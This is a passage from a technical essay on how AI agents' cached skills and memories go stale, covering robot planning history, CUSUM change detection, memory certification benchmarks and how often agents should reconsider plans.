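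Switching from a cached routine back to the general procedure halfway through a task is harder for an agent than for a compiler, which can reconstruct the program's variables. An agent can't restore a bank balance after a mistaken payment has gone out. The guard therefore has to run before the first step that is hard to undo. If the routine stops later than that, the general procedure needs a record of the completed steps, or it may pay the customer twice.

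SkillCache has some of these parts. It keeps the original skill, and when a program fails, it hands that step to the model, along with the error message and the program's source, then resumes the compiled plan. Ni and colleagues compare a failed program to a failed guard, but V8's guard tests the assumption itself, while SkillCache counts a program as failed only if it exits with an error twice, runs out of time or leaves out a promised output. Under this rule, refund₁₀₀ would pay the $80, exit normally and count as a success. Ni and colleagues leave to future work the problem of invalidating programs when the skill or its environment changes.

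### Robot plans, learned rules and their costs

AI researchers had a version of this scheme twenty years before the first compilers with deoptimisation. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a robot that moved boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS wrote the robot's plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. A "triangle table" stored each plan, recording the facts each step needs and whether each fact comes from an earlier step or must already be true.

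Suppose a robot plans to fetch a box from the next room by going through the door and then pushing the box back through it. The first step requires the robot to be in its starting room and the door to connect the two rooms. The second requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, and the table shows that the first step put the robot there. Before each action, PLANEX finds the latest point in the plan from which everything still needed is true, and continues from there. If there is no such point, STRIPS makes a new plan. Fikes and colleagues considered replanning after every step but rejected it because it would take too much computation.

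They also had to decide what to hold fixed. A stored plan is more useful if it works for any box and any room, but replacing every name with a blank can break it. If the robot's special push works only from room R2 into room R1, the plan has to keep R2. STRIPS found such cases by redoing the proof that each step's conditions held, with blanks in place of names, and checking which blanks had to take a particular value for the proof to work.

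On the second of five test problems, STRIPS took 3 minutes 54 seconds to plan with stored plans and 9 minutes 42 seconds without them. It could solve the fifth problem, which needed eleven steps, only with stored plans.

The triangle table is better than most records that language-model agents keep today, because it records why each step is there. But it can contain only facts that somebody wrote into the descriptions of the robot's actions. When an action repeatedly fails to have its listed effect, Fikes and colleagues suggest correcting the description, narrowing the conditions for the action or repairing the action itself, but they offer no method for doing so. They add that the problem arises only with real robots, because simulated ones behave as described.

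In the 1980s, explanation-based learning applied a similar idea to reasoning in general. The learner starts with general rules, called a domain theory, and one worked example. It uses the theory to prove why the example is correct, keeps only the facts used in the proof, and replaces particulars with variables. From one $80 refund, it could prove that the payment was allowed because the amount was under the $100 limit, and then store the rule "pay refunds up to $100". The rule leaves out the customer's name because the proof didn't use it.

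Frank van Harmelen and Alan Bundy showed in 1988 that, for logic programs, this method is essentially equivalent to partial evaluation. The domain theory is the program being specialised, and the example mainly guides the learner to a useful part of it. The equivalence also shows how learned rules can become stale. If the limit is in the domain theory, every rule the learner derived using the limit can become stale when it changes, including rules that no longer mention it.

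Explanation-based learning normally adds its rules to the original theory and keeps that theory available. *Lazy Partial Evaluation* describes a hybrid that also stores what it learned from failed proofs, so its rules together are equivalent to the original definition and can replace it. Replacing the definition makes later searches faster, but it would be risky for an agent in a changing office, which needs the general procedure to fall back on when a guard fails.

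Soar, a general-purpose AI system from the same decade, learned such rules automatically. When Soar couldn't choose what to do, it set up a subgoal and reasoned about it. It then stored the result as a rule, called a chunk, whose conditions were the earlier facts used in the reasoning. In 1986 its designers, John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell, described how chunks could be over-general. One cause is reasoning from absence. Suppose Soar approves a refund partly because a search within the subgoal found no sign of fraud. No earlier fact records that absence, so the chunk can't include it as a condition, and Soar may approve the next refund without a search. Such a rule is wrong from the start rather than stale. A language model that summarises its own log can easily leave out the same sort of condition.

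Learned rules also cost something when they don't apply, because the system has to check their conditions. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, noted that the total benefit of using such knowledge has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Steven Minton's 1990 article on the resulting "utility problem" gives the formula:

$$\text{utility}=(\text{average savings}\times\text{application frequency})-\text{average match cost}$$

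The match cost is the time it takes to check a rule's conditions. If a rule saves 2 seconds when it applies, applies in one case out of fifty and takes 0.1 seconds to check, its utility is $2\times 0.02-0.1=-0.06$ seconds. Each such rule slows the system down, so a system can learn many correct rules and end up slower than before. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* attributes the excess computation that Soar's rules require to information lost in learning, and describes a version in which the computation needed to use a rule provably stays within a fixed bound set by the problem solving it replaces.

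Checking a cached decision's guards is part of its match cost. Minton's formula counts only time, so it favours removing the guards, as does a benchmark with a fixed environment.

### Where the analogy fails

The designers of a partial evaluator can prove that it preserves a program's meaning. Flückiger and colleagues proved this for several standard optimisations in code with assumptions, including the removal of unreachable branches. Nobody has such a proof for a model that turns a summary of its own run into a skill. The skill may leave out a step, or include one that happened to be harmless the first time.

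Careful compilation from logs can come fairly close. El Yadouni and Li tested an automated version of their rule for linking a value to the earlier tool call that supplied it. On 15,775 such links in travel-planning dialogues, the rule found 94% of the true links, and 93% of the links it reported were correct. That is a good result for a simple rule, but if a workflow depends on ten links, each with an independent 93% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only about half the time.

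Their full compiler can also decline to produce a workflow. It did so for a task that involved changing a music playlist, because the logs didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs, and either guess could have damaged somebody's library. In a test on payment requests, a workflow compiled from two runs was used on a third, where the recipient could be found only in the phone's contacts. Neither earlier run had looked there, so the workflow escalated and sent nothing. A cautious system should behave this way, though two tasks are not much evidence.

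More fundamentally, an agent has no fixed general program to specialise. The value of power(2, 3) is always 8, but a model that deliberates twice about the same refund may take different steps and even reach different answers, so a log shows only one route that worked. For example, El Yadouni and Li first reported that the payment workflow needed two ways of finding a recipient, then discovered that the phone's contacts alone would have been enough in all three runs.

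The hardest problem for an agent is that many of its inputs are not listed anywhere. The definition of power names $x$ and $n$, so a partial evaluator has a complete list of what it might hold fixed. The backup agent had no input called "the second copy is on a different disk", and an agent could work for months without anyone thinking to add one. Guards can test only the assumptions that somebody has identified. For the others, the first evidence may be that outcomes have started to look different, and the agent then has to work out whether something has changed or it has just had a run of bad luck.

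## The mathematics of detecting a stale memory

When a cached decision gives a wrong result, the agent can't tell from that one result whether anything has changed, because even sound cached decisions fail occasionally. Factory inspectors have the same problem with a machine that sometimes makes a bad part. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspectors' statistics to AI agents' memories, meaning cached decisions that replace several steps of reasoning with one.

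Suppose a memory fails with probability $q_0$ while it is healthy and with a higher probability $q_1$ once it is stale. The agent can't observe either probability and learns only from checked uses, in which a verifier (such as a unit test or a database query) determines whether the outcome was correct.

Suppose a healthy memory fails 5% of checks ($q_0=0.05$) and a stale one fails 25% ($q_1=0.25$). A stale memory often fails only some checks because a change may affect only some cases, as the lower refund limit affected only refunds between $50 and $100. Retiring a memory that fails at least twice in ten checks would catch a stale one 76% of the time, but it would also discard a healthy one 9% of the time, so repeated use of this rule would soon remove most good memories. Requiring four failures would spare nearly all the healthy ones but leave stale ones in use for longer.

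A change detector is a rule that monitors outcomes and signals when they no longer fit the earlier pattern. $A$ is the average number of checked uses before a false alarm, when the detector retires a healthy memory. $D$ is the detection delay, the average number of checked uses between a change and the signal, for the least favourable history. A good detector has a large $A$ and a small $D$, but every detector has to trade one against the other.

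### Keeping a running total

E. S. Page published the standard solution, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Bourazas, in *Statistical Process Control*, contrasts it with the older Shewhart chart, which judges each observation by itself. The Shewhart chart works for large, abrupt shifts, but it ignores earlier observations, and a small, lasting shift shows up only when recent observations are considered together.

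1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each checked use, add points for a failure or subtract points for a success.
3. If the total has dropped below zero, set it back to zero.
4. When the total reaches a threshold $h$, retire the memory.

In symbols, with $Y_n$ for the $n$th checked outcome and $f$ for its points,

$$S_n=\max\{0,\;S_{n-1}+f(Y_n)\}$$

The reset in step 3 is easy to overlook, but it stops a memory from building up credit during a long healthy period.

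The best points for each outcome depend on how much more likely that outcome is if the memory is stale than if it is still valid. A failure is $0.25/0.05=5$ times as likely, and a success is $0.75/0.95\approx0.79$ times as likely. Taking the natural logarithm of these ratios gives points that can be added, about $+1.61$ for a failure and $-0.24$ for a success. It should therefore take about seven successes to offset one failure.

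With scores rounded to $+7$ and $-1$, a healthy memory's total changes by $0.05\times7-0.95=-0.6$ points per check on average, so it stays near zero. A stale memory's total rises by an average of $0.25\times7-0.75=1$ point per check. The stale memory's total reaches a threshold of 43 after roughly forty checks, while the healthy memory's total takes about 200,000.

### What a vote counter tests for

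Many agents already keep a score for each memory, adding a point when it helps and subtracting one when it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that if such a score has an upper limit, it is equivalent to a CUSUM detector. The limit does the same job as CUSUM's reset to zero.

Equal votes are the right weights only if a failure is exactly as strong evidence of staleness as a success is of health. For $q_0=0.05$, that requires $q_1=0.95$. The counter is therefore tuned to detect a memory that goes from being right 95% of the time to being wrong 95% of the time, although nobody chose that target. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, the total moves by an average of $0.25-0.75=-0.5$ points per check, which is away from the threshold, as it would be for a healthy memory, but more slowly.

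It can still signal, but only after an unlucky run of failures. For a counter with equal votes and threshold $H$, the average number of checks before it signals is

$$N(q)=\frac{1}{1-2q}\left(\frac{(1-q)\,(k^H-1)}{1-2q}-H\right),\qquad k=\frac{1-q}{q}$$

where $q$ is the current failure rate, other than one half. Putting in $q_0$ gives $A$, and putting in $q_1$ gives $D$. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms 19 times rarer, but it also triples the delay. The weighted detector pays much less for the same caution:

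| Checked uses per false alarm | Delay with equal votes | Delay with +7 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| About 160,000 | 232 | 41 |
| About 3 million | 716 | 54 |

Zhou and colleagues generalise this into three regimes, which depend on $\mu_1$, the average number of points per check after the change:

$$D\approx\frac{\ln A}{\theta_0\mu_1}\ \ (\mu_1>0),\qquad D\approx\frac{(\ln A)^2}{(\theta_0\sigma_1)^2}\ \ (\mu_1=0),\qquad D\asymp A^{\gamma}\ \ (\mu_1<0)$$

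Here $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the points after the change, $\theta_0$ converts points into units of evidence, and $\asymp$ means "equal up to a constant factor". The delay grows with the logarithm of $A$ if the total drifts upwards, with the square of that logarithm if it has no drift, and as a power of $A$ if it drifts downwards. In the example, $\gamma=\ln3/\ln19\approx0.373$, so making false alarms ten times rarer multiplies the counter's delay by about 2.4. The same improvement adds only about ten checks to the delay of a well-tuned detector.

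With equal votes, these regimes correspond to a stale memory failing more than, exactly, or less than half the time. An equal-vote counter is therefore a reasonable way to detect changes that break a memory completely, but a poor way to detect changes that break a quarter of its cases.

The right weights depend on $q_1$, which nobody knows before the change. If false alarms must be rare and a developer can specify the smallest failure rate worth catching, tuning the detector for that rate gives the best worst-case performance.

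### Counters that bank credit

The problem is worse when the score has no upper limit. ExpeL and ACE are two published agent designs that store lessons from earlier tasks as text. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, ExpeL gives a new lesson an importance of 2, adds or subtracts 1 for each vote, and deletes the lesson when its importance reaches 0. ACE counts each lesson's helpful and harmful uses, and its released code flags a lesson once the harmful count is above zero and at least as high as the helpful count.

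A lesson that has succeeded 300 times has about 300 points, and neither rule removes it until it has lost them. If it now fails more than half the time, it will eventually be removed. If it fails a quarter of the time, it gains more points than it loses and may stay forever. Zhou and colleagues show that, with a failure rate of $q_1=0.25$, the probability of never removing such a memory is at least $1-2q_1=0.5$ under ACE's rule and $1-\left(q_1/(1-q_1)\right)^2\approx0.89$ under ExpeL's. Those figures apply even if the memory goes stale before its first check. A long record of success makes removal practically impossible. One memory in their experiments had passed 90 checks when its failure rate rose to 27%, and the chance of either rule ever removing it was below $10^{-39}$.

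Some systems also let confidence decay over time, which amounts to a time limit like the one in web caching. Under one published rule that cuts confidence by 0.1% at every request, even a perfectly reliable memory that serves 1% of requests lasts for only about four uses.

One memory from the experiments shows this in practice. It answers questions about who lives in the state where a given university is located. The agent formed it from a question about Louisiana Tech University, and its first 2,982 trusted answers were all correct. Zhou and colleagues then edited the facts to move many universities. For example, they moved Cardiff University to Hong Kong, but the memory still named a resident of the university's old location. The memory's failure rate rose from zero to 63%.

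For this memory, their detector added 2.995 points for each failure and subtracted 0.333 for each success, with a threshold of 7. The next four checked answers were wrong, right, wrong and wrong, which took the total to 2.99, 2.66, 5.66 and 8.65. The detector retired the memory after 43 uses, 29 of which gave stale answers. An ExpeL-style counter had accumulated 333 points by the time of the edit and needed about 1,250 checks to lose them, but the test ended after 346, by which time the memory had given 2,427 stale answers. This is an extreme case for the counter, because the memory was popular and more than half the test remained after the edit.

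### Earning trust before the first use

A detector can only limit the damage from a memory that the agent already trusts. Zhou and colleagues also require the memory to pass a test, which they call certification, before the agent trusts it. During the test, the memory runs in shadow mode. The agent still reasons through each task and uses the result, while the software records the answer the memory would have produced and the verifier checks some of those answers.

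Suppose a good memory is right 95% of the time and a bad one 75%, and the developer accepts a risk $\delta=0.05$ of trusting a bad one. The memory's score starts at 1. Each checked success multiplies it by $0.95/0.75\approx1.27$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.05/0.25=0.2$. When the score reaches $1/\delta=20$, the agent may use the memory.

A bad memory's score doesn't grow on average, because its average multiplier is $0.75\times1.27+0.25\times0.2\approx1$. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore look at the score after every check without raising the risk that a bad memory ever reaches 20 above 5%.

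A good memory's score grows, and its logarithm rises at an average rate per check given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily outcomes tell two possibilities apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx0.144$$

The score has to reach 20, whose natural logarithm is about 2.996, so certification takes about $2.996/0.144\approx21$ checked uses. Thirteen successes in a row would be enough, but each failure means about seven more are needed. If the verifier checks only one use in ten, certification takes about 208 uses, or four years for a routine that runs weekly.

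### The certification load

If the facts change during those four years, the evidence collected before the change no longer counts. Zhou and colleagues combine the speed of change and the speed of learning into one number, the certification load:

$$\Theta=\frac{\nu\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

$\nu$ is the rate at which the facts behind a task change, measured per request that the agent receives. $\delta$ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad memory between one change and the next, $p$ is the share of uses that the verifier checks, and KL is the average evidence from one check. If task $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of all requests, the share of requests that still need full reasoning is at least about

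$$F(\Theta)=\sum_i\pi_i\left(1-e^{-\Theta/\pi_i}\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit that no method can beat in the worst case as $\delta$ becomes small, whether or not anyone announces when facts change. The proof assumes that facts change at random times and that the agent can judge each memory only by that memory's checked outcomes. A test that restarts after each announced change comes close to this limit.

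As an illustration, suppose that the facts behind each task change about once in 10,000 requests. With the numbers above, $\Theta=0.0001\times208=0.0208$.

| Task's share of requests | Requests that arrive during certification | Share of the task's requests a trusted memory can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,040 | 90% |
| 1% | 20,800 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 208,000 | Almost none |

Rare tasks change before the agent can learn whether to trust its memory of them. In 30 simulated streams, certification never succeeded for any of the 200 least popular of the 300 tasks. One question type, about the record labels of a college's graduates, had passed 8 of the 39 checks needed for certification when an edit made the memory stale.

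Lowering the risk $\delta$ increases the load fairly slowly, because $\delta$ enters only through its logarithm. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the load by 2.3, while checking one use in a hundred instead of one in ten multiplies the load by ten.

Lowering the load may also do little to reduce reasoning if demand is spread over many rare tasks. When the $i$th most common task has a share proportional to $i^{-s}$, a pattern called Zipf's law, the share of requests that need reasoning grows roughly as $\Theta^{1-1/s}$ when the load $\Theta$ is small. Zhou and colleagues estimate $s$ at 1.15 to 1.26 for two large collections of questions. With $s=1.2$ the exponent is one sixth, so halving the share of requests that need reasoning would require a load 64 times smaller.

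### Why a silent change can defeat certification

A fact may change without notice when a memory needs only one more success to be trusted. The stale memory is still right some of the time, and its next success completes the test. The software cannot detect that most of the evidence predates the change.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into an impossibility proof for rules that use only a task's own checked outcomes, with no information about changes. Suppose bad memories can be right up to 75% of the time and the accepted risk is 5%. Once a task gets more than about one check for every fourteen changes, no such rule that ever trusts a memory can stay within that risk after every change. Nearly any task worth caching is checked more often than that.

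They can still guarantee that an agent will rarely trust a bad memory based on evidence gathered entirely after a change. The guarantee doesn't cover evidence carried over from before the change. An alarm that discards the old evidence shortens the dangerous period, but eliminating it requires some announcement of changes. This is another reason to record where a refund limit came from, so that an edit to the policy can trigger a new test.

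### Comparing a memory with fresh reasoning

A memory doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because fresh reasoning also makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues put the break-even reliability at

$$r^*=a-\frac{m-1}{L}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of fresh reasoning, $m$ is the number of steps it takes and $L$ is the price of an error, measured in steps. If fresh reasoning is right 90% of the time, takes three steps, and an error costs as much as 40 steps, a memory is worth using when it is right more than 85% of the time. It is the utility problem again, with facts that can change and a price on errors.

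In practice nobody knows $a$ exactly, and estimating it first can invalidate the guarantee. In one example with a nominal risk of 5%, a memory exactly at break-even passed the test 34% of the time when the estimate came from 20 runs, and still passed 8% of the time when it came from 1,000.

Their certificate avoids the estimate by running the memory and fresh reasoning on the same request. The memory gains credit for the steps it saves and for being right when fresh reasoning is wrong, and it loses credit for being wrong when fresh reasoning is right. The software treats these differences as bets in the same kind of game and trusts the memory once $1 has grown to $20. After that, a CUSUM detector with weights estimated for that memory checks for staleness. When notified of a change, the full version restarts any test in progress, withdraws a trusted memory and forms a new one.

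### Edited facts in KQA-STREAM

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, KQA-STREAM, from a public database of facts about people, places and works. It has 300 question types with 60 questions each, and each question takes two to four steps. For example, the agent may have to find a film's producer and then the awards that producer was nominated for. To simulate change, they made three sequences of 24 edits, and each edit gave new values to 25% or 60% of the relevant entries.

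The agent answers step by step, choosing one link in the database per model call. A memory stores a table of answers for a question type, so the model only has to recognise the type. The tests used 30 streams of 200,000 requests for each of five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A few question types were very common and most were rare. The verifier checked a random 10% of memory uses.

ExpeL and ACE normally use a language model's votes. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with verified outcomes, so the table compares the retirement rules using better evidence than the original systems have. It shows stale answers per 10,000 requests when no method received notice of changes.

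| Model | ExpeL-style counter | ACE-style counter | Certificate and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

The counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers, partly because they classify almost every memory as trusted and so answer more requests from memory. To compare detection alone, Zhou and colleagues ran each retirement rule on the same 156 stale memories, with the same checks. At the end of the stream, 50% were still in use under the ExpeL-style rule, 47% under the ACE-style rule and 2% under the detector. Average time to retirement, capped at 10,000 uses, was 4,069 uses under the ExpeL-style rule, 3,949 under the ACE-style rule and 67 under the detector. Each stale memory gave about 1,350 stale answers under either counter and 38.5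 under the detector.

Most of this sixty-fold gap probably comes from accumulated credit. In a related comparison, a counter with equal votes and a capped score took only about four to six times as many uses as the detector. Developers who can't estimate failure rates could still get much of the benefit by capping the score.

The advice about seven successes also needs care, because the formula for the weight is more reliable than any particular number. Most edits in this benchmark broke the affected memories almost completely, with average stale failure rates between 75% and 90%. On four of the five models, the best fixed weight for a failure was less than one success. On 217 memories that had gone only partly stale, the best weight was five to seven, close to the theory's prediction of 4.8, but weighting failures and successes equally took only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses.

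On Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning was right 37.9% of the time. The full certificate, with notices of every change, reached 64.8% with 21% fewer model calls. The counters reached about 62% with 43% to 46% fewer calls. When Zhou and colleagues combined calls and errors into one total, counting each error as twenty fresh answers, the counters and the certificate did not differ significantly on any model. A benchmark that reported only that total would not show a large difference in staleness.

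They also tested storing the path through the database instead of the answers and following it again at each use. On Qwen3-8B, with no certification and no retirement, this gave 95 stale answers per 10,000 requests, compared with 1,290 for stored answers. Looking up facts again therefore seems to remove most staleness of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues' plan cache relies on the same idea. But the edits changed facts and left the correct path alone, so the test didn't cover cases where the procedure itself should change.

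### When notices go missing

If somebody announces every change, withdrawing the affected memories prevents stale answers. Zhou and colleagues hid some of the notices to see how quickly this protection fails. The figures are again stale answers per 10,000 requests, now averaged over the five models.

| Changes announced | Withdraw on notice only | Withdraw on notice, with detector |
|---|---|---|
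| All | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

Missing one notice in five leads to 125 stale answers, because each affected memory stays in use until the end. The detector cuts this number by a factor of 9 to 12. An organisation that trusts its change log should still check outcomes, unless it is very sure the log is complete.

When only the correctness of answers counted, the certificate never led the agent to trust a memory that was no better than fresh reasoning after costs. Such a memory was under test in 5,779 periods between changes. But about 10% of the answers from trusted memories were still wrong. The 5% risk applies to the decision to trust a memory, and a trusted memory may give wrong answers more often than that.

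### Real changes in Wikidata

Artificial edits let researchers choose how much becomes outdated at once. For a more natural test, Zhou and colleagues replayed the years 1992 to 2016 using facts with recorded dates from Wikidata, a public database. They chose 72 question types whose answers had changed in that period and ran 8,000 requests for each year on four of the models.

Real changes were much milder. In a typical year, only 3.3% of a question type's answers changed. The counters again gave more stale answers, but they were also right more often:

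| Method | Correct answers | Stale answers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reasoning every time | 17.5% | 0 |
| ExpeL-style counter | 39.1% | 241 |
| ACE-style counter | 39.1% | 238 |
| Certificate, withdrawing on notice | 33.7% | 0 |
| Certificate, restarting tests on notice | 35.6% | 80.5 |
| Certificate without notices | 38.4% | 99.5 |

Caution lowered accuracy here because the agent has to use fresh reasoning while a memory waits for certification, and fresh reasoning was wrong more than four times out of five. Withdrawing a memory because 3% of its answers have changed also discards the 97% that haven't changed. If all wrong answers are equally harmful, the counters were the better choice on this test.

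The version without notices came within a point of the counters' accuracy and gave fewer than half as many stale answers. The conflict may therefore be smaller than the 5.4-point gap between the counters and the most cautious version suggests. If a stronger model's fresh reasoning were right 90% of the time, waiting for certification would reduce accuracy much less, though it would still cost money.

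The evidence on retirement is weaker here than in KQA-STREAM. Of 70 stale memories, the counters left 84% in use at the end and the detector left 37%, but 44 of the 70 had gone stale only in the final year, so no method had much time to catch them. The detector was still about twenty times as fast as the counters.

### Stored programs

The last test most closely resembles a skill library. Zhou and colleagues used 521 short programming tasks with hidden test inputs. The agent has up to three attempts to write a function, test it and repair it. Each memory is a program that has already produced a correct answer, and the agent runs that program again on later inputs.

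Each timeline contained 14 changes. Six were announced changes to requirements, such as a request to sort the output, and each affected 22 tasks. The other eight imitated changes to Python and were unannounced. Over streams of a million requests, the ExpeL-style and ACE-style counters gave 518 and 510 stale answers per 10,000, while a certificate with the same information gave 10.1. The rate fell to 2.0 with notices of the requirement changes, and to 0.01 when the agent also withdrew every program that mentioned a changed Python feature.

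The gap is so large because most of these programs had never failed before they went stale. If $q_0$ is close to zero, a single failure is strong evidence of a change. The detector retired half of these programs within 30 stale uses, or about three checks. The best rule with one weight and one threshold for all memories took 874 stale uses to retire half, because its settings also had to work for programs that failed occasionally while healthy.

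The cautious method was also the most accurate in this test, at 84.9%, compared with about 82% for the counters and 76.2% for fresh reasoning. But it used 17% more model calls than fresh reasoning, because shadow mode both reasons afresh and tests the memory. It took 23% fewer steps only when running a stored program counted as a step, like a model call. A developer who adopted this method to reduce the bill for model calls would have paid more.

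The unannounced changes were a weak test of silent change. In a pilot, one change caused nearly all the failures. It removed some old type names from Python, which produces an error message. The other seven changes together broke at most seven programs per model.

### What the detector cannot see

These methods depend on a verifier that is always correct, which most office work lacks. When Zhou and colleagues made the verifier give the wrong verdict 5% of the time in KQA-STREAM, memories needed nearly twice as many checks before they were trusted, and accuracy averaged over the five models fell from 43.6% to 37%. With 20% wrong verdicts, it fell to about 28%. Bad memories were not trusted more often, because far fewer memories of any kind passed. The experiments also assume that checks require no model calls. A shop that needs a manager to review one refund in ten would have to account for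 the manager's time.

All five models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and much of the memories' advantage in the database tests comes from replacing reasoning that was usually wrong. Zhou and colleagues think the accuracy gain is specific to that benchmark but expect the staleness finding to transfer. That expectation is reasonable for the detectors, because the proofs don't depend on the model, but the best balance between trust and caution will differ for a model that rarely errs.

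The results assign every error the same loss $L$, whether the agent names the wrong award or deletes the last copy of a file. A developer could set a higher $L$ for dangerous memories so that they are trusted less readily, but the detector would still have to wait for failures to happen. Stopping after 38 stale answers is a good result for questions about films but would be disastrous for deletions, which still need a safeguard that acts before the file is deleted.

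Detection can be slow even in a favourable case. Suppose the shop's refund routine never failed before the limit changed and now mishandles 5% of refunds. The detector can signal at the first checked failure, but if one refund in ten is checked, that takes an average of 200 refunds, about ten of them mishandled.

The backup routine is worse because free disk space is its measure of success. This makes $q_1=q_0$, so the checks provide no evidence and no choice of weights will retire the routine. A verifier that tried to restore a file from several months ago would report a failure on its next run.

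## Simulations of how often an agent should reconsider its plan

A change detector relies on failures, but an agent can also look for a change before anything fails by stopping now and then to reconsider what it is doing. Each stop takes time, so researchers have used simulations since about 1990 to work out how often an agent should stop. Most of these simulations concern a plan within one task, not a routine stored for months, but in both cases the agent must choose between carrying on and thinking again.

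### Plans as commitments

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from. They conclude that an agent with limited time must treat its plans as partly settled. For example, a person who has decided to attend a meeting thinks about how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. If she kept reconsidering whether to go, having a plan would save her no thought.

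Their design has a compatibility filter and an override mechanism. The filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, using a test that takes much less computation than deliberation. The override mechanism lists conditions under which the agent reconsiders its plans despite a conflict. The agent is cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it keeps its plan.

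Their example is Rosie, a repair robot on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty terminal. If Rosie finds that the contrast is simply turned off, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because turning a knob takes far less work than fitting a tube. If Rosie finds that the old tube could be repaired, it may conclude that repair is slightly better, but the comparison will have taken more time than the repair saves.

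No override mechanism gets every such case right. One that reopened plans only when reconsidering them was worthwhile would need the result of the deliberation in advance, and then the agent could switch plans without deliberating. Tuning the mechanism to avoid wasted deliberation makes the agent miss more worthwhile changes, and vice versa.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies this scheme to language-model agents. The agent commits to a workflow or a queue of tool calls and reconsiders it when new evidence appears, a precondition fails or the risk is too high. If a cached decision has no guards, the agent has no mechanism for overriding that commitment.

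### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In later work, a "bold" agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, and a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every step. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared the two in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had introduced the year before. Holes appear on the grid and later vanish. The agent, a simple program, picks a hole, plans a route to it and scores points if it arrives before the hole vanishes. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

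Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast holes appeared and disappeared relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took, during which the agent made no progress towards a hole. When planning was slow, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent so much of their time planning. When planning took little time and the world changed fast, cautious agents did as well as bold ones, because bold agents kept walking to holes that no longer existed.

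They also tried a bold agent with one extra rule: make a new plan if the target disappears. This agent beat more cautious ones throughout. The rule checks the plan's most important premise, that the target still exists, and adds no deliberation until that premise fails.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to fetch fuel, build stockpiles and decide whether to look for tiles that matched a hole's shape, which earned more points. She tested 14 levels of commitment, from an agent that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it perceived. She ran 51 trials of each level at each of 11 rates of environmental change. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent needed one tick to move one square.

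The most committed agent did better at every rate of change, but its advantage rose and then fell as the world sped up. At the slowest and fastest settings, the difference could have been due to chance. Pollack explains this pattern by two losses that both grow with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring them saves little. As change speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think, so commitment helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few of the available tasks, so each opportunity it ignores matters more.

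In both studies, commitment usually helped in a changing world. At the extremes it became a handicap in the earlier study, but it never did in Pollack's experiment. These results don't really conflict, because her factorial design did not vary planning time and so did not separately test the quick planning that favoured caution in the earlier study. Her filtering strategy also lets sufficiently important options through, so an agent using it ignores less than one that simply finishes every plan.

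### Letting the agent choose

A designer who fixes an agent's boldness in advance has to guess how fast its world will change. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, proposed an agent that makes this choice as it goes, by treating deliberation as one more action with an estimated value. In Tileworld their rule is to keep going as long as

$$d<\frac{\bar d}{n}$$

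where $d$ is the distance to the current target, $\bar d$ is the average distance from the agent to a square on the grid, and $n$ is the number of holes that have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the target is 6 squares away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole expected, the agent carries on. With two, the right-hand side falls to 5 and it reconsiders.

When planning took no time, bold agents beat cautious ones up to a rate of change of about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and cautious agents did better above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning was slow, the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

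Oddly, the adaptive agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain this by noting that more can happen while the agent plans. But their Tileworld rule also has no term for planning time, so slower planning can only raise $n$ and trigger more planning. A better rule would probably have made the agent reconsider less often.

The agent also needs to know how quickly holes appear. Schut and Wooldridge gave it the correct figures, which never changed during a run, and they describe this as a demanding assumption. It is more demanding for an office agent, because someone would have to use perhaps two or three past changes to a refund policy to estimate how often it changes.

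### How often language-model agents should plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in language models. They had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search for a route through a partly visible network. The model wrote a new plan at every step, at longer intervals (every two, four or eight steps, and so on), or never. In both environments, it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency.

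They describe the choice as a balance. An agent should plan when the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

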